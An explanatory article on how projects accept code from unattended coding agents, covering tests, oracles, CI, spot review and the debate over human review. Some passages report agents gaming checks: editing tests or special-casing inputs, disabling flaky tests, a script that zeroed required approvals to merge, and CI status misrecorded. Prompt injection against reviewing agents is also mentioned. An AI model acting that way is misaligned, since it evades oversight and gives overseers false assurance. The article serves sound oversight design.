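# Verifying Code from Unattended Coding Agents: Evaluation Design and Test Coverage

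## How code from an unattended agent is accepted or rejected

A coding agent is an AI system that writes and changes software by opening files, editing them, running commands and using the output to choose its next step. In many teams, a programmer still reads the agent's code before it becomes part of the product. When an agent is unattended, no person reads its code before the project accepts it. The project instead accepts or rejects each change (one unit of code) by a rule, usually based on tests, which are small programs that run the new code on chosen inputs and check what it returns. An evaluation suite is a fixed, versioned set of such tests, or of whole programming tasks, that the agent cannot alter and whose results determine acceptance.

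Deciding whether to accept agents' code has become a pressing problem because agents now produce more code than people can comfortably read. On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, contributors submit changes as pull requests, which a project can merge or reject. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that 110 million of the pull requests opened there in September 2026 began as an agent's draft. That was more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. GitHub counted only the agents it could detect, so the true share is probably higher. The figure doesn't show how many of these drafts a person later read.

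Code review has slowed as coding agents have increased the amount of code to review. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared companies before and after they adopted coding agents, using differences in when they adopted them. The paper's November update covers 655 firms and found that pull requests rose by 35.7% after adoption, while the time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%, as reported in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. An earlier version of the paper also found that a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers seem to have caught much of what was wrong with the extra code, but this took more time. A team that removes human review to save that time needs another way to catch the same faults.

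Engineers also report strain on code review. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents* (Kerner, 2026) summarises a 2026 report by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, which surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery. Manual review was still the norm, with 82% saying that developers read most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 11% said they mostly checked that the code runs and passes its tests, so their decisions already depend mainly on tests. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the figures may warrant some caution. *Level Up! AI-Driven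 Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at one multinational software company and also found a heavier burden on reviewers. Those who used AI review reported no less difficulty keeping up.

### The working loop

Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, describe a coding agent as a loop. A model proposes an action, a harness (the ordinary software around the model) carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action, until it submits the work or something stops it. On a typical task the loop goes like this:

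1. The agent receives a specification, the written statement of what the software must do. This can be a careful document or a two-line complaint from a user.
2. It reads the existing code and edits it.
3. It runs a test suite, a collection of tests that run together.
4. If a test fails, it reads the error message, repairs the code and runs the suite again, perhaps dozens of times.
5. It reports that it is done and submits the change.
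6. An acceptance rule outside the loop merges the change or rejects it.

The report in step 5 is weak evidence because it comes from the same model that wrote the code. The passing test run before it is better evidence, but it covers only the tests available to the agent, and Ferris and Bonilla note that agents may modify their own tests. The decision to accept or reject the code should therefore be made in step 6. Many projects already have a process for this step, such as continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests every submitted change, or spot review, where a person reads a sample of the changes.

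The simplest acceptance rule is that every test must pass, but missing results can make it look as if the rule has been met when it hasn't. Ferris and Bonilla studied a software platform for a healthcare practice whose operator had no training in software engineering and did not review the code line by line. Agents wrote the code, a separate agent reviewed it, and the operator tried each change in a private copy of the system before approving it. One of the project's reports calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result. If 90 of 100 checks pass and the other 10 never run, this method gives a pass rate of 100%. An audit in the same project also stopped running without producing any failure. This evidence comes from one project with one operator, but the mistake is easy to make anywhere. Fixing the number of tests in advance and counting each missing result as a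 failure prevents it.

### A program that splits a bill

A small function shows what a specification and a test look like in practice. `allocate(total, weights)` splits a bill among several people. The total is a whole number of cents, and the weights, one per person, set the proportions: weights of `[1, 1, 1]` ask for an equal split, and `[1, 2]` charges the second person twice as much as the first. The function returns a list of what each person pays, also in whole cents. The difficulty is that 100 cents among three people comes to 33⅓ each, and nobody can pay a third of a cent. The specification has four requirements:

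1. The parts sum to the total.
2. Leftover cents go to the people with the largest remainders, and where remainders tie, to the earlier person in the list. (A remainder is the fraction of a cent left over when a person's exact share is cut to whole cents.)
3. A refund is a split of a negative total, so that `allocate(-100, weights)` refunds 100 cents.
4. A full refund returns to each person what that person paid.

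An agent that received this specification might submit the following Python program:

```python
def allocate(total, weights):
    W = sum(weights)
    base = [total * w // W for w in weights]
    left = total - sum(base)
    order = sorted(range(len(weights)),
                   key=lambda i: (-(total * weights[i] % W), i))
    for i in order[:left]:
        base[i] += 1
    return base
```

The operator `//` divides and rounds down to a whole number, and `%` gives the remainder. The program first gives each person a rounded-down share and works out how many cents are left over. It then gives those cents, one each, to the people with the largest remainders. Ties go to the person with the earlier position.

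For 100 cents and weights `[1, 1, 1]`, `W` is 3. Each person's base share is 100 // 3 = 33, which leaves one cent. All three remainders equal 1, so position breaks the tie and the first person pays the extra cent. The result is `[34, 33, 33]`, which sums to 100.

With weights `[1, 2, 4]`, `W` is 7 and the exact shares are 14²⁄₇, 28⁴⁄₇ and 57¹⁄₇ cents, so the remainders differ. The base shares of 14, 28 and 57 again sum to 99. The second person has the largest remainder and pays the leftover cent, so the result is `[14, 29, 57]`.

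### Tests, oracles and wrong verdicts

Each of these calculations can become a test. One test calls `allocate(100, [1, 1, 1])` and passes if the answer is `[34, 33, 33]`; another calls `allocate(100, [1, 2, 4])` and passes if the answer is `[14, 29, 57]`. An oracle is whatever determines whether an output is correct. In each of these tests, it is the expected list, which someone worked out by hand. The test writer could also compare the program's output with that of a reference implementation, a separate program for the same specification that people already accept as correct.

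Suppose that an agent had submitted a simpler program, which ignores remainders and always gives the leftover cents to the people at the start of the list. On the equal split it returns `[34, 33, 33]`, which is correct. On weights `[1, 2, 4]` it returns `[15, 28, 57]`, which breaks the second requirement. If the suite contained only the equal-split test, this program would be a false accept, meaning wrong code that passes the suite. Adding the test with unequal weights would catch this program, but other wrong programs might still pass.

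The opposite mistake is a false reject, in which correct code fails the suite. If the test writer misremembers the tie rule and writes `[33, 33, 34]` as the expected answer, every correct program fails. A human programmer might dispute the test and get it corrected. An unattended agent may instead change the code until the test passes, and the suite then accepts a program that charges the wrong person.

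How easily such things happen depends partly on which tests the agent can see. The agent can run visible tests while it works, as in steps 3 and 4 of the loop. It never sees held-out tests, which run only after it submits its code. If the agent can see the equal-split test, it could pass it with a program that always returns `[34, 33, 33]`, but that program would fail any held-out test that expects a different answer.

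Tests that the agent writes itself need even more caution. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when an AI system produces both the code and the tests, the tests stop being independent evidence, because someone must now check whether they capture what the user wanted. Often nobody checks them. In public GitHub projects that merge some pull requests without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found no review on 69% of the agents' changes to tests, against 25% of their bug fixes. The projects apparently treat test changes as low-risk, which makes sense when a person reads the code, but much less sense when passing the tests is enough for code to be merged.

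False accepts are hard to count in real projects because nobody knows which merged changes are wrong until a fault appears, but later fixes give indirect evidence. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged agent pull requests with 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds of a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agent pull requests. If 10 in 100 human merges needed a fix, for example, about 15 in 100 agent merges would. Human reviewers and tests can both miss faults, so the ratio measures the whole acceptance process in these projects, not just their test suites.

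### Judging a change and measuring an agent

People use fixed sets both to judge a change and to measure an agent, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A set for judging a change contains tests for one specification, such as the four requirements on `allocate`, and gives a verdict on one piece of code. To measure an agent, people use a set of many separate tasks, each with its own tests, and calculate the share that the agent solves. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) describes SWE-bench, a widely used set of this kind, which has 2,294 problem reports from GitHub projects and scores each fix with hidden tests. A team might use such a score to decide whether to let an agent run unattended at all.

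Suppose an agent scores 95% on 1,000 tasks, and a team lets it work unattended because of that score. The agent then submits `allocate`. The score summarizes results on 1,000 other pieces of code and includes no test of `allocate`. Even if the agent does as well on new work as it did on the tasks, about one change in twenty will be wrong, and the score doesn't help identify which ones.

The 95% may also not apply to the change at hand, because it is an average. Suppose the agent solves 99% of 900 easy tasks and 59% of 100 hard ones. It then solves 891 + 59 = 950 of the 1,000 tasks, or 95%. If splitting money in whole cents belongs with the hard tasks, the relevant number is 59%.

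The score also counts passes, and a pass can be a false accept. Let *p* be the share of tasks on which the agent's code is really right, *a* the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, and *r* the share of right solutions that they reject. Then

score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*.

If an agent writes correct code for 90% of tasks, and the tests accept all correct code and half of the incorrect code, its pass rate is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. The pass rate alone can't distinguish this agent from one that is correct on 95% of tasks and is graded by perfect tests.

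A verdict on one change doesn't measure how reliable the agent is. If `allocate` passes every test, that is evidence about `allocate`, but the agent's next change could be far worse. The agent's reliability does, however, affect how likely an accepted change is to be wrong. Suppose a test suite catches four out of five wrong changes and never rejects a right one. If an agent that is right 95% of the time submits 1,000 changes, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The suite accepts 10 of the wrong ones, so about 1% of the 960 accepted changes are wrong. If the agent is right only 80% of the time, the same suite accepts 40 wrong changes out of 840, or nearly 5%.

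## How an evaluation suite differs from continuous integration and spot review

Most software teams already use continuous integration (CI), and when agents write more code than anyone can read, a team may read only a sample of it. A team that does both may still need an evaluation suite, because the three practices differ in what they compare the code with and in who controls the comparison.

In continuous integration, the tests are part of the shared codebase, and the people who write the code also write and update them. With an evaluation suite, whoever writes the code, in this case the agent, has no control over the tests. Spot review has no fixed tests and relies on a person's judgement of a sample of the changes.

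| | Evaluation suite | Continuous integration | Spot review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the checks | Someone other than the builder, working from the specification | The project's developers, including the builder, who adds tests with each change | Nobody in advance; the reader decides what to look for |
| What the builder can see or edit | Can see the visible tests but not the held-out ones, and can edit neither | Can usually see and edit all of them | Can't see or edit anything, because the check is the reader's judgement |
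| What the code is compared with | Answers that follow from the specification | Behaviour that the existing tests recorded | The reader's understanding of what the software should do |
| When it happens | After the builder submits a change | On every submitted change, and again after each correction | Before or after merging, on a sample of changes |
| What a pass shows | This code gave the right answers on this version of the suite | This change broke nothing that the tests check | The reader found no fault in the changes they read |

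Suppose an agent adds `allocate`, the bill splitter, to a project that has 3,000 tests. None of them calls `allocate`, because they predate it. All 3,000 pass, which shows that the new function hasn't broken any existing behavior they check. The agent also adds one test, which splits 100 cents equally and expects `[34, 33, 33]`. CI runs 3,001 tests and reports success, even if the agent has submitted the faulty version that always gives leftover cents to the people at the start of the list. A suite written from the specification would include unequal weights such as `[1, 2, 4]`, and the faulty version would fail. A spot reviewer might also notice the mistake if this change is in the sample.

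### When the author works until CI is green

Programmers developed CI to catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. CI assumes a cooperative author. A programmer who breaks a test usually did so by accident and wants to know, so most projects can let authors edit the tests. When a requirement changes, somebody has to update the expected answers, and the author generally knows which ones.

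An agent may instead treat passing tests and checks as the goal. Osmani (2026), in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code*, describes the `/ship` command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The command opens a pull request, watches it for up to seven days, and works on failing checks, merge conflicts and review comments as they come in. The agent can get past a failing test by correcting the code, but it could also add a special case for the test's input, change the expected answer or run the test again. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, warns that flaky tests, which can pass and fail on the same code, train an agent to rerun them instead of fixing the code.

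Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence that a CI pass provides. Suppose a project's CI passes one in ten wrong versions of a change. If attempts are independent, an agent that submits 20 different wrong versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9²⁰), compared with 10% for a programmer who submits one. Real attempts aren't independent, and the agent may well find a correct version along the way, so the figure is only illustrative. But anyone who sees only the final green result can't tell how many attempts came before it.

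An agent with enough access can also change the rules around the tests. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) studied 786 merged pull requests from twelve weeks at Bashi AI, a London fintech startup where Manji is the technical lead. Agents contributed to at least 657 of them. The team was introducing a rule that each change needed a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. On 29 September, an agent's script set the required number of approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the setting ten seconds later. On 1 October, a merge script recorded four merges as having passed CI. Three of them had failed the required test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The script had read a summary status instead of the test's own result.

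Manji found such merges by checking whether GitHub's records showed, before each merge, an approval and a passing test run on the exact version merged. From 3 October the team left enforcement on, and all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding automatic dependency updates, met this standard. So enforcement worked when agents didn't switch it off, though they still had the credentials to do so.

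### Spotify's checks inside the loop

Spotify uses unattended agents to change code across thousands of software components. *Background Coding Agents*, which it published in December 2025, ranks three ways this can fail. The least serious is that the agent produces no pull request, which is a minor annoyance. If the agent produces a pull request that fails CI, an engineer has to decide whether to repair half-finished work. The most serious failure is a pull request that passes CI but is wrong, because people struggle to spot such errors when reviewing changes across thousands of components. Some components also have few or no tests, so CI can catch little in them.

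Spotify responded by putting checks inside the agent's working loop. The agent can call a tool to check its work at any time, but it has no information about what the tool does. The system chooses checks that suit the component. For example, if it finds a `pom.xml` file, which marks a project that uses the Java build tool Maven, it activates the Maven checks. When a check fails, the tool returns only the most relevant error messages. All relevant checks run again before the agent can open a pull request, and if one fails, the pull request doesn't open.

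A second language model then compares the change with the original instructions. Spotify added this judge because some agents did things nobody had asked for, such as refactoring code or disabling flaky tests. The judge vetoes about a quarter of sessions, and the agent corrects course in about half of those. Spotify had not yet evaluated the judge, so these figures don't show how many vetoes were right or how many bad changes it missed.

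Spotify's checks are visible tests even though the agent can't see how they work, because it can run them while coding and use the error messages. The tests themselves may also sit in the component's code, which the agent can edit. Spotify reports that without these loops its agents often produced code that didn't work, so the checks help. They help less with the failure Spotify worries about most, a fault that the component's tests miss, because running those tests earlier and more often won't reveal it. Only the judge might. Spotify also planned to let the agent act on CI results, as a slower "outer loop" around the fast one. That would give the agent more feedback, but it would also make CI another set of checks that the agent tries to satisfy.

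### Spot review as sampling

Spot review resembles inspection in a factory, where an inspector examines a few items from each batch. Suppose agents submit 200 changes in a week, 6 of them are faulty, and a person reads 20 chosen at random. The chance that all six faulty changes are among the 180 that nobody reads is

(180/200) × (179/199) × (178/198) × (177/197) × (176/196) × (175/195) ≈ 0.53.

If six of 200 changes are faulty, a random sample of 20 has a 47% chance of containing at least one of them. On average, the sample contains 0.6 of the faulty changes, and the other 5.4 go unread. A reader who notices every fault in the sample therefore has a 47% chance of finding any. If the reader notices only half of the faults in the changes they read, that chance drops to 27%.

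Reading more changes helps only gradually. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the six faulty changes, the person would have to read 78 of the 200, and would still miss 3.7 of the six on average. Finding no faults in a sample is also weak evidence that the other changes are correct. Even if 26 of the 200 changes were faulty, a random sample of 20 would contain none of them about one time in twenty.

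Sampling is much better at estimating how often agents make mistakes. Someone who reads 20 changes a week for a year reads about 1,000. If 3% of all changes are faulty and the reader recognises the faults, the estimate will usually fall between 2% and 4%. The team could then see whether a new model or a new type of work has made faults much more common. A reader may also find a kind of fault nobody had thought of, and the team can add a test for it to the evaluation suite.

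The estimate depends on choosing the changes at random. A team that reads the riskiest-looking changes instead will probably find more faults per hour, but it can't infer from them how many faults the other changes contain. With either method, a faulty change that the team doesn't read goes into the product unless something else stops it.

### The argument for ending human code review

If reading a sample stops so few bad changes, a team could go back to reading everything. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for the opposite, which is to stop requiring people to read most changes at all. The argument runs roughly as follows:

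1. Teams review code to find defects, enforce style, spread knowledge and keep everyone aware of how the codebase is changing.
2. Agents can serve each of these goals at least as well as people, at lower cost and on every change.
3. When agents write the code and people must review it, the review gives little real assurance and delays delivery.
4. As agents catch more faults, fewer remain for people to find, while people's time costs as much as before. For routine changes, the cost of mandatory human review now exceeds the benefit.
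5. Teams should therefore replace it with checks by an independent agent, and call in people only when that agent is unsure or the change is risky.

Monperrus relies on earlier research and presents no new experiment. Studies at Microsoft found that reviewers mostly commented on style, small improvements and the intent of the code, and rarely caught deep logic errors. The best agents went from solving under 2% of SWE-bench tasks to over 70% in roughly two years. Other studies found that AI reviewers' comments were often comparable in quality to those of trained people.

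This evidence doesn't fully support the claim about goals. SWE-bench measures whether an agent can write a fix that passes the tests, not whether it can notice that someone else's passing fix is wrong. The Microsoft research also found that review was mainly valuable for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. Monperrus proposes that agents share knowledge by writing explanations and summaries when code merges. Monperrus concedes that teams may lose informal conversations this way, and suggests pair programming and mentoring to make up for it.

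There is also little evidence that people merely rubber-stamp agents' code. Monperrus supports this claim with a 2015 paper, which predates coding agents. Chen and Stratton's company data suggest otherwise, since the extra code brought no significant change in bug reports per developer. However, their data also show longer waits for approval, which supports Monperrus's claim about delay. At some volumes, people can't read every change. Anthropic (2026) merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day by September. At ten minutes per change, reading 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours of work every day.

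Monperrus also replies to several objections. One is that a person who is unsure about a change will typically say so, while an AI reviewer may silently approve it. Monperrus proposes requiring agreement among several independent agents and training them to report uncertainty. Another is that the reviewing model may have the same blind spots as the one that wrote the code, in which case teams can add models that specialise in security. An attacker could also hide instructions to the reviewing agent in the code, and Monperrus acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against this.

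Monperrus replies that code review was never the right place to judge architecture or ethics. In this view, architecture belongs in design documents and dedicated reviews, and ethical scrutiny belongs in requirements and in monitoring after release. This may be right in principle, but it helps only teams that do those things. In other teams, code review might be the only time a second person looks at the design.

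The proposal is milder than the paper's title. Monperrus would keep human review for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code where a named person must bear legal responsibility, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has access to. A supporter of human review could accept most of this and still disagree about how many changes fall into that last group.

### The case for keeping people in review

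One reason to keep reading code is to understand it. In *Software Factories, Light and Dark*, Osmani (2026) uses the term "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands. Dex Horthy, co-founder of the software company HumanLayer, ran an automated code factory for about four months without anyone looking at the code. According to Osmani, it ended in a major failure that took painstaking manual debugging to pinpoint. This is a single second-hand account, but it is plausible. Tests can keep passing while the code becomes harder to follow, so when something breaks, nobody knows where to look.

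The programmer Armin Ronacher, quoted in Willison (2026), writes that before agents, someone who wanted to change a colleague's storage layer usually had to read the colleague's code and ask questions. Much of this was waste, he writes, but some of it was how two people found out whether they still agreed about how the system worked. By contrast, InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. This was probably true of large projects long before agents, so the worry is more about parts of a system that nobody understands.

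Accountability is another reason for human review. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes open-source project policies that generally permit AI-written contributions but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability. A test suite can't be held accountable to customers or a regulator for an incorrect bill. But making a person responsible for a change does little for its quality if that person never looks at it.

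People can also find faults that nobody wrote a test for. The specification of `allocate` doesn't cover the case where every weight is zero, and the program would crash there because it divides by the sum of the weights. A suite that covers just the four written requirements would pass it, while a reader might ask about the missing case. The two engineers Manji surveyed at Bashi AI both said review mattered when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. One of them ran an agent's test five times and saw it fail three times, although CI had passed. They found review much less useful when they only read the changed lines or confirmed what CI already showed. Two people's answers can't settle much, but they suggest that a reviewer who brings no outside knowledge adds little to the tests.

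Some changes therefore need more human review than others. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) would decide how much by considering how much damage a failure could do, how long the code will be in use and how many people need to understand it. In *Software Factories*, Osmani would let an agent's work go unread if it is covered by a check that takes few resources, runs often and is hard to fake. One example is a nightly job that fixes a single known style problem and opens one small pull request. A person should still read changes to authentication, billing and public interfaces. By that standard, someone should read `allocate` even though it is short, because it decides what people pay.

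### How people review agents' changes in practice

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents opened in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% had reviews only from agents. The remaining 16% had visible human participation. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that humans looked at is probably higher.

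These figures don't mean that people neglect agents' code in particular. In projects that had both kinds of pull request, people visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the human-written ones. But among reviewed pull requests, people were the only commenters on 8% of the agents' and 25% of the human-written ones. On the agents' pull requests, 26% of people's comments were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix something, compared with under 2% on the human-written ones. Duma and colleagues didn't measure whether either kind of review found faults.

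AI-generated code seems to take people more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Many developers seem to have given up on reading every line. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code. Half required additional human review for high-risk changes, while 38% relied on automated tests or CI. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did, though a team may later need those records to find out who approved a change.

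Bashi AI's approval records don't reliably show whether a person reviewed a change. For 71 of its 263 merges under the enforced rule (27%), the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent had submitted every one of those approvals. Manji had made some of the decisions and left others to an agent, but nobody recorded which, and GitHub shows them all as approvals by the technical lead. The other 192 merges didn't necessarily have human reviews either, because one engineer also had agents read the code and draft the review before checking their findings and deciding. That engineer later approved two changes on condition that someone first fixed a problem. GitHub counted these as ordinary approvals, and the changes went in without the fix.

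A team that estimated how many changes its people had read by counting approvals could therefore be very inaccurate, and any fault rate calculated from that count would be wrong too. Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts and counting only approvals from accounts that no agent can use.

### How the Claude Code team reviews its code

Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's code. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes the checks on that code. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests and the build, and a second agent reviews the change without the first one's context. CI then runs, and a failure blocks the merge. Several agents look for bugs, other agents vote on each finding, and a separate review covers security. A classifier estimates how risky the change is and determines whether zero, one or two people must approve it. After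 approval, the checks run again on the latest version of the codebase. Anthropic's employees use the new version first, and the team can quickly switch off or undo changes that cause problems.

According to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, by a developer who blogs as paddo (2026), changes to the files for billing, the program's auto-updater and CI always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a person's. The team aims to have at most one person involved in most changes, and that person can be the author. It also tracks incidents and reverts (merged changes it later had to undo) to check that saving reviewers' time doesn't just create repair work.

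Merged pull requests more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the number of reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2), so users may have encountered about as many bad changes as before. Reverts also exclude faults that nobody noticed and those the team fixed with a further change. But the drop in the share is still impressive, because the team has made changes easier to undo, which would tend to raise it.

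Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16% of pull requests got substantive review comments before agents took over much of the reviewing, compared with 54% afterward. Substantive comments aren't necessarily correct, and paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude and may share Claude's blind spots. The team does test its reviewer, however, by turning each past incident into a test case and dropping any change to the reviewer's instructions, tools or model that doesn't raise its score. These test cases measure the reviewing agent, while CI tests and human approvals judge each code change.

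### Cases that blur the lines

Some arrangements, such as a CI suite that the agent can't edit, don't fit into one column of the table. The `/ship` command won't commit pending changes to the `.github/` folder, where projects on GitHub usually keep their CI settings, or to files that hold rules for agents. This protects the instructions for running the tests, but not necessarily the tests, which are usually elsewhere in the codebase.

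A team can also lock the tests so that they stay the same while the agent works. If someone wrote the tests from the specification of the new code, the CI server is then running an evaluation suite. If the tests only record how the old code behaved, locking them stops the agent from weakening them, but a pass still shows only that the old behaviour survived. In both cases, the agent can see the tests and may fit its code to them.

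A locked suite also needs a version number. Bashi AI's required check was a single job called `test` until 7 October, when the team split it into several jobs followed by a final job, also called `test`. GitHub records that `test` passed before each merge, but not what it contained at the time. Two changes can therefore have the same recorded result after passing different checks.

A reviewer who reads only the tests is harder to classify. One of the engineers at Bashi AI checks the tests that the agent wrote and looks for overcomplicated code. If a person reads, corrects and locks the tests for `allocate` before the agent starts, those tests become an evaluation suite with human-checked expected answers. The reader could notice, for example, that `[33, 33, 34]` breaks the rule on ties and correct it before any code depends on it.

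Reading the tests after the agent has finished is weaker. The reader can still spot a wrong answer, but the agent may have chosen tests that its code passes, so the reader must also notice missing cases, such as one with unequal weights. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers would also pass, because the reader never looks at the code. If the person reads the tests for only some of the changes, this is a spot review of tests, and the same arithmetic applies as for any other sample.

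Approval by an agent under a written policy also falls between categories. Anthropic's *Claude Ship*, a set of review agents now in beta, follows a file in which a team sets which changes Claude may approve and which must wait for named people. A team can start in observe mode, where Claude posts its decisions but approves nothing, and switch to enforcement once those decisions match its reviewers' decisions. Observe mode measures the agent, using the reviewers' decisions as the expected answers. If the reviewers only skimmed the changes, close agreement would show that Claude approves what they would, including their mistakes.

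## Where the expected answer comes from

A test needs an input and a way to judge the output. Inputs are easy to get, because a computer can generate millions at random. Judging the output is harder, because someone or something has to supply the expected answer, and that answer can be wrong. Researchers call this the test oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015) wrote the standard survey of it, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*.

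### Answers worked out by hand

The simplest oracle is an expected value that someone works out from the specification, such as `[14, 29, 57]` for 100 cents and weights `[1, 2, 4]`. The usual mistake is misreading the specification. For example, if three people with equal weights split a refund of 100 cents, each person's exact share is −33⅓ cents. In the specification, cutting a share to whole cents could mean dropping the fraction, which gives −33, or rounding down, which gives −34.

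A test writer who drops the fraction gets shares that add up to −99. The missing cent goes to the first person, and the expected answer is `[-34, -33, -33]`. A writer who rounds down gets shares that add up to −102, so the first two people each give back a cent, and the expected answer is `[-33, -33, -34]`. The `allocate` program also rounds down, because it uses `//`, so it passes the second writer's test. But the first person paid 34 cents and gets back only 33, which breaks the fourth requirement, so both the program and the test are wrong.

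Sion and April (2026) warn in *Who Verifies the Builder?* that code and tests that come from the same reading of a specification can agree with each other and both be wrong. Having someone else write the tests helps, but it doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Sion and April cite an older experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program tended to fail on the same inputs.

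A test can also require something that the specification leaves open. In Sion and April's own experiment, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the tests that verifying agents wrote failed a correct program, mostly for this reason. Some required a service to accept passwords made of characters that can't be encoded. Even a low rate matters when a program must pass every test. If each test independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a suite of 40 tests has a 33% chance of containing at least one wrong test.

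### Answers from another program

With a reference implementation, nobody has to work out each expected answer. The tester runs both programs on the same inputs and looks for differences. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a project in which Anthropic produced a new interpreter for part of the Python language and compared it with CPython, the standard interpreter, on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

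When the two programs give different results, someone still has to find out which one is wrong. If both have the same fault, the comparison misses it. The reference also settles questions that the specification leaves open, such as what `allocate` should do when every weight is zero. If the reference returned a list of zeros, the comparison would reject a program that reports an error, although neither breaks a written requirement.

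An earlier version of the same program can also serve as the reference. A developer saves the current code's outputs and requires later versions to reproduce them. This works well for a change that shouldn't alter the results, such as making `allocate` faster. But the saved outputs also include the results of any old faults. If the developer recorded the version that always gives leftover cents to the people at the start of the list, the expected answer for weights `[1, 2, 4]` would be `[15, 28, 57]`, and a correct program would fail.

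### Properties that need no expected answer

A tester can also check a property that should hold for every input. In property-based testing, the tester states the property and describes the permitted inputs, and a tool generates inputs to find one that breaks it. For `allocate`, one property is that the parts sum to the total. The tool can check this on thousands of random bills without anyone working out what each person should pay.

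The property is weak, however, because the wrong answers `[15, 28, 57]` and `[100, 0, 0]` also sum to 100. Requiring each part to be within one cent of the exact share rules out `[100, 0, 0]` but not `[15, 28, 57]`, where the largest error is five-sevenths of a cent. To catch `[15, 28, 57]`, the tester has to require that nobody who pays a leftover cent has a smaller remainder than someone who doesn't. The check then has to calculate remainders itself, so it can make the same rounding mistake as the program.

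Weak properties are easy to overlook. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues illustrate the method with a test that checks whether each item in a sorting function's result is no larger than the next. A function that always returned an empty list would pass this test.

A metamorphic relation is a property that links two or more runs of a program. One example is the fourth requirement of `allocate`, that a full refund must be the charge with its signs reversed. The program charges `[34, 33, 33]` and refunds `[-33, -33, -34]`, so it fails this requirement, and the tester can see that without deciding what "cut to whole cents" means. The relation doesn't show whether the charge or the refund is wrong. A program that computed every refund by reversing the signs of the charge would always satisfy the relation, even if all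 its charges were wrong.

A relation can also sound right but be false, such as "if a bill goes up by one cent, nobody should pay less." With weights `[3, 3, 1]`, the exact shares of 10 cents are 4²⁄₇, 4²⁄₇ and 1³⁄₇. The third person has the largest remainder and pays the leftover cent, so the correct answer is `[4, 4, 2]`. The exact shares of 11 cents are 4⁵⁄₇, 4⁵⁄₇ and 1⁴⁄₇. The two leftover cents go to the first two people, so the correct answer is `[5, 5, 1]`, and the third person pays less than before. Mathematicians call this the Alabama paradox, after a case in which the same rounding method would have given Alabama one fewer seat in a larger US Congress. A suite containing this relation would reject every correct version of `allocate` once it tried these two bills.

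Maaz and colleagues had an agent read the code and documentation of more than 100 popular Python packages, propose properties and test them. The agent produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 of them and judged 56% of those to be valid bugs. One property was that samples from the Wald distribution, which can only be positive, are never negative. Testing it exposed a fault in NumPy, and the maintainers have since merged a fix. Another property was that a function for the date of Easter always returns a Sunday. It doesn't for some years in the Julian calendar, but the package's maintainers replied that this was intended.

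The agent used Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model, so current agents may well propose better properties. The Easter case would still be hard for them, because the answer depended on an assumption that only the maintainers could confirm. A 56% hit rate is useful for bug-hunting because a person reviews each report before anyone changes the code. But an acceptance rule that rejected code on the same evidence would reject a lot of correct code.

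### How an audit of contest tests checked its own answers

AtCoder, a Japanese site that runs programming contests, judges submissions with hidden tests. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong programs among 20,375 human submissions that AtCoder had accepted across 106 problems. To call an accepted program wrong, they needed an oracle they could defend when it disagreed with AtCoder's verdict.

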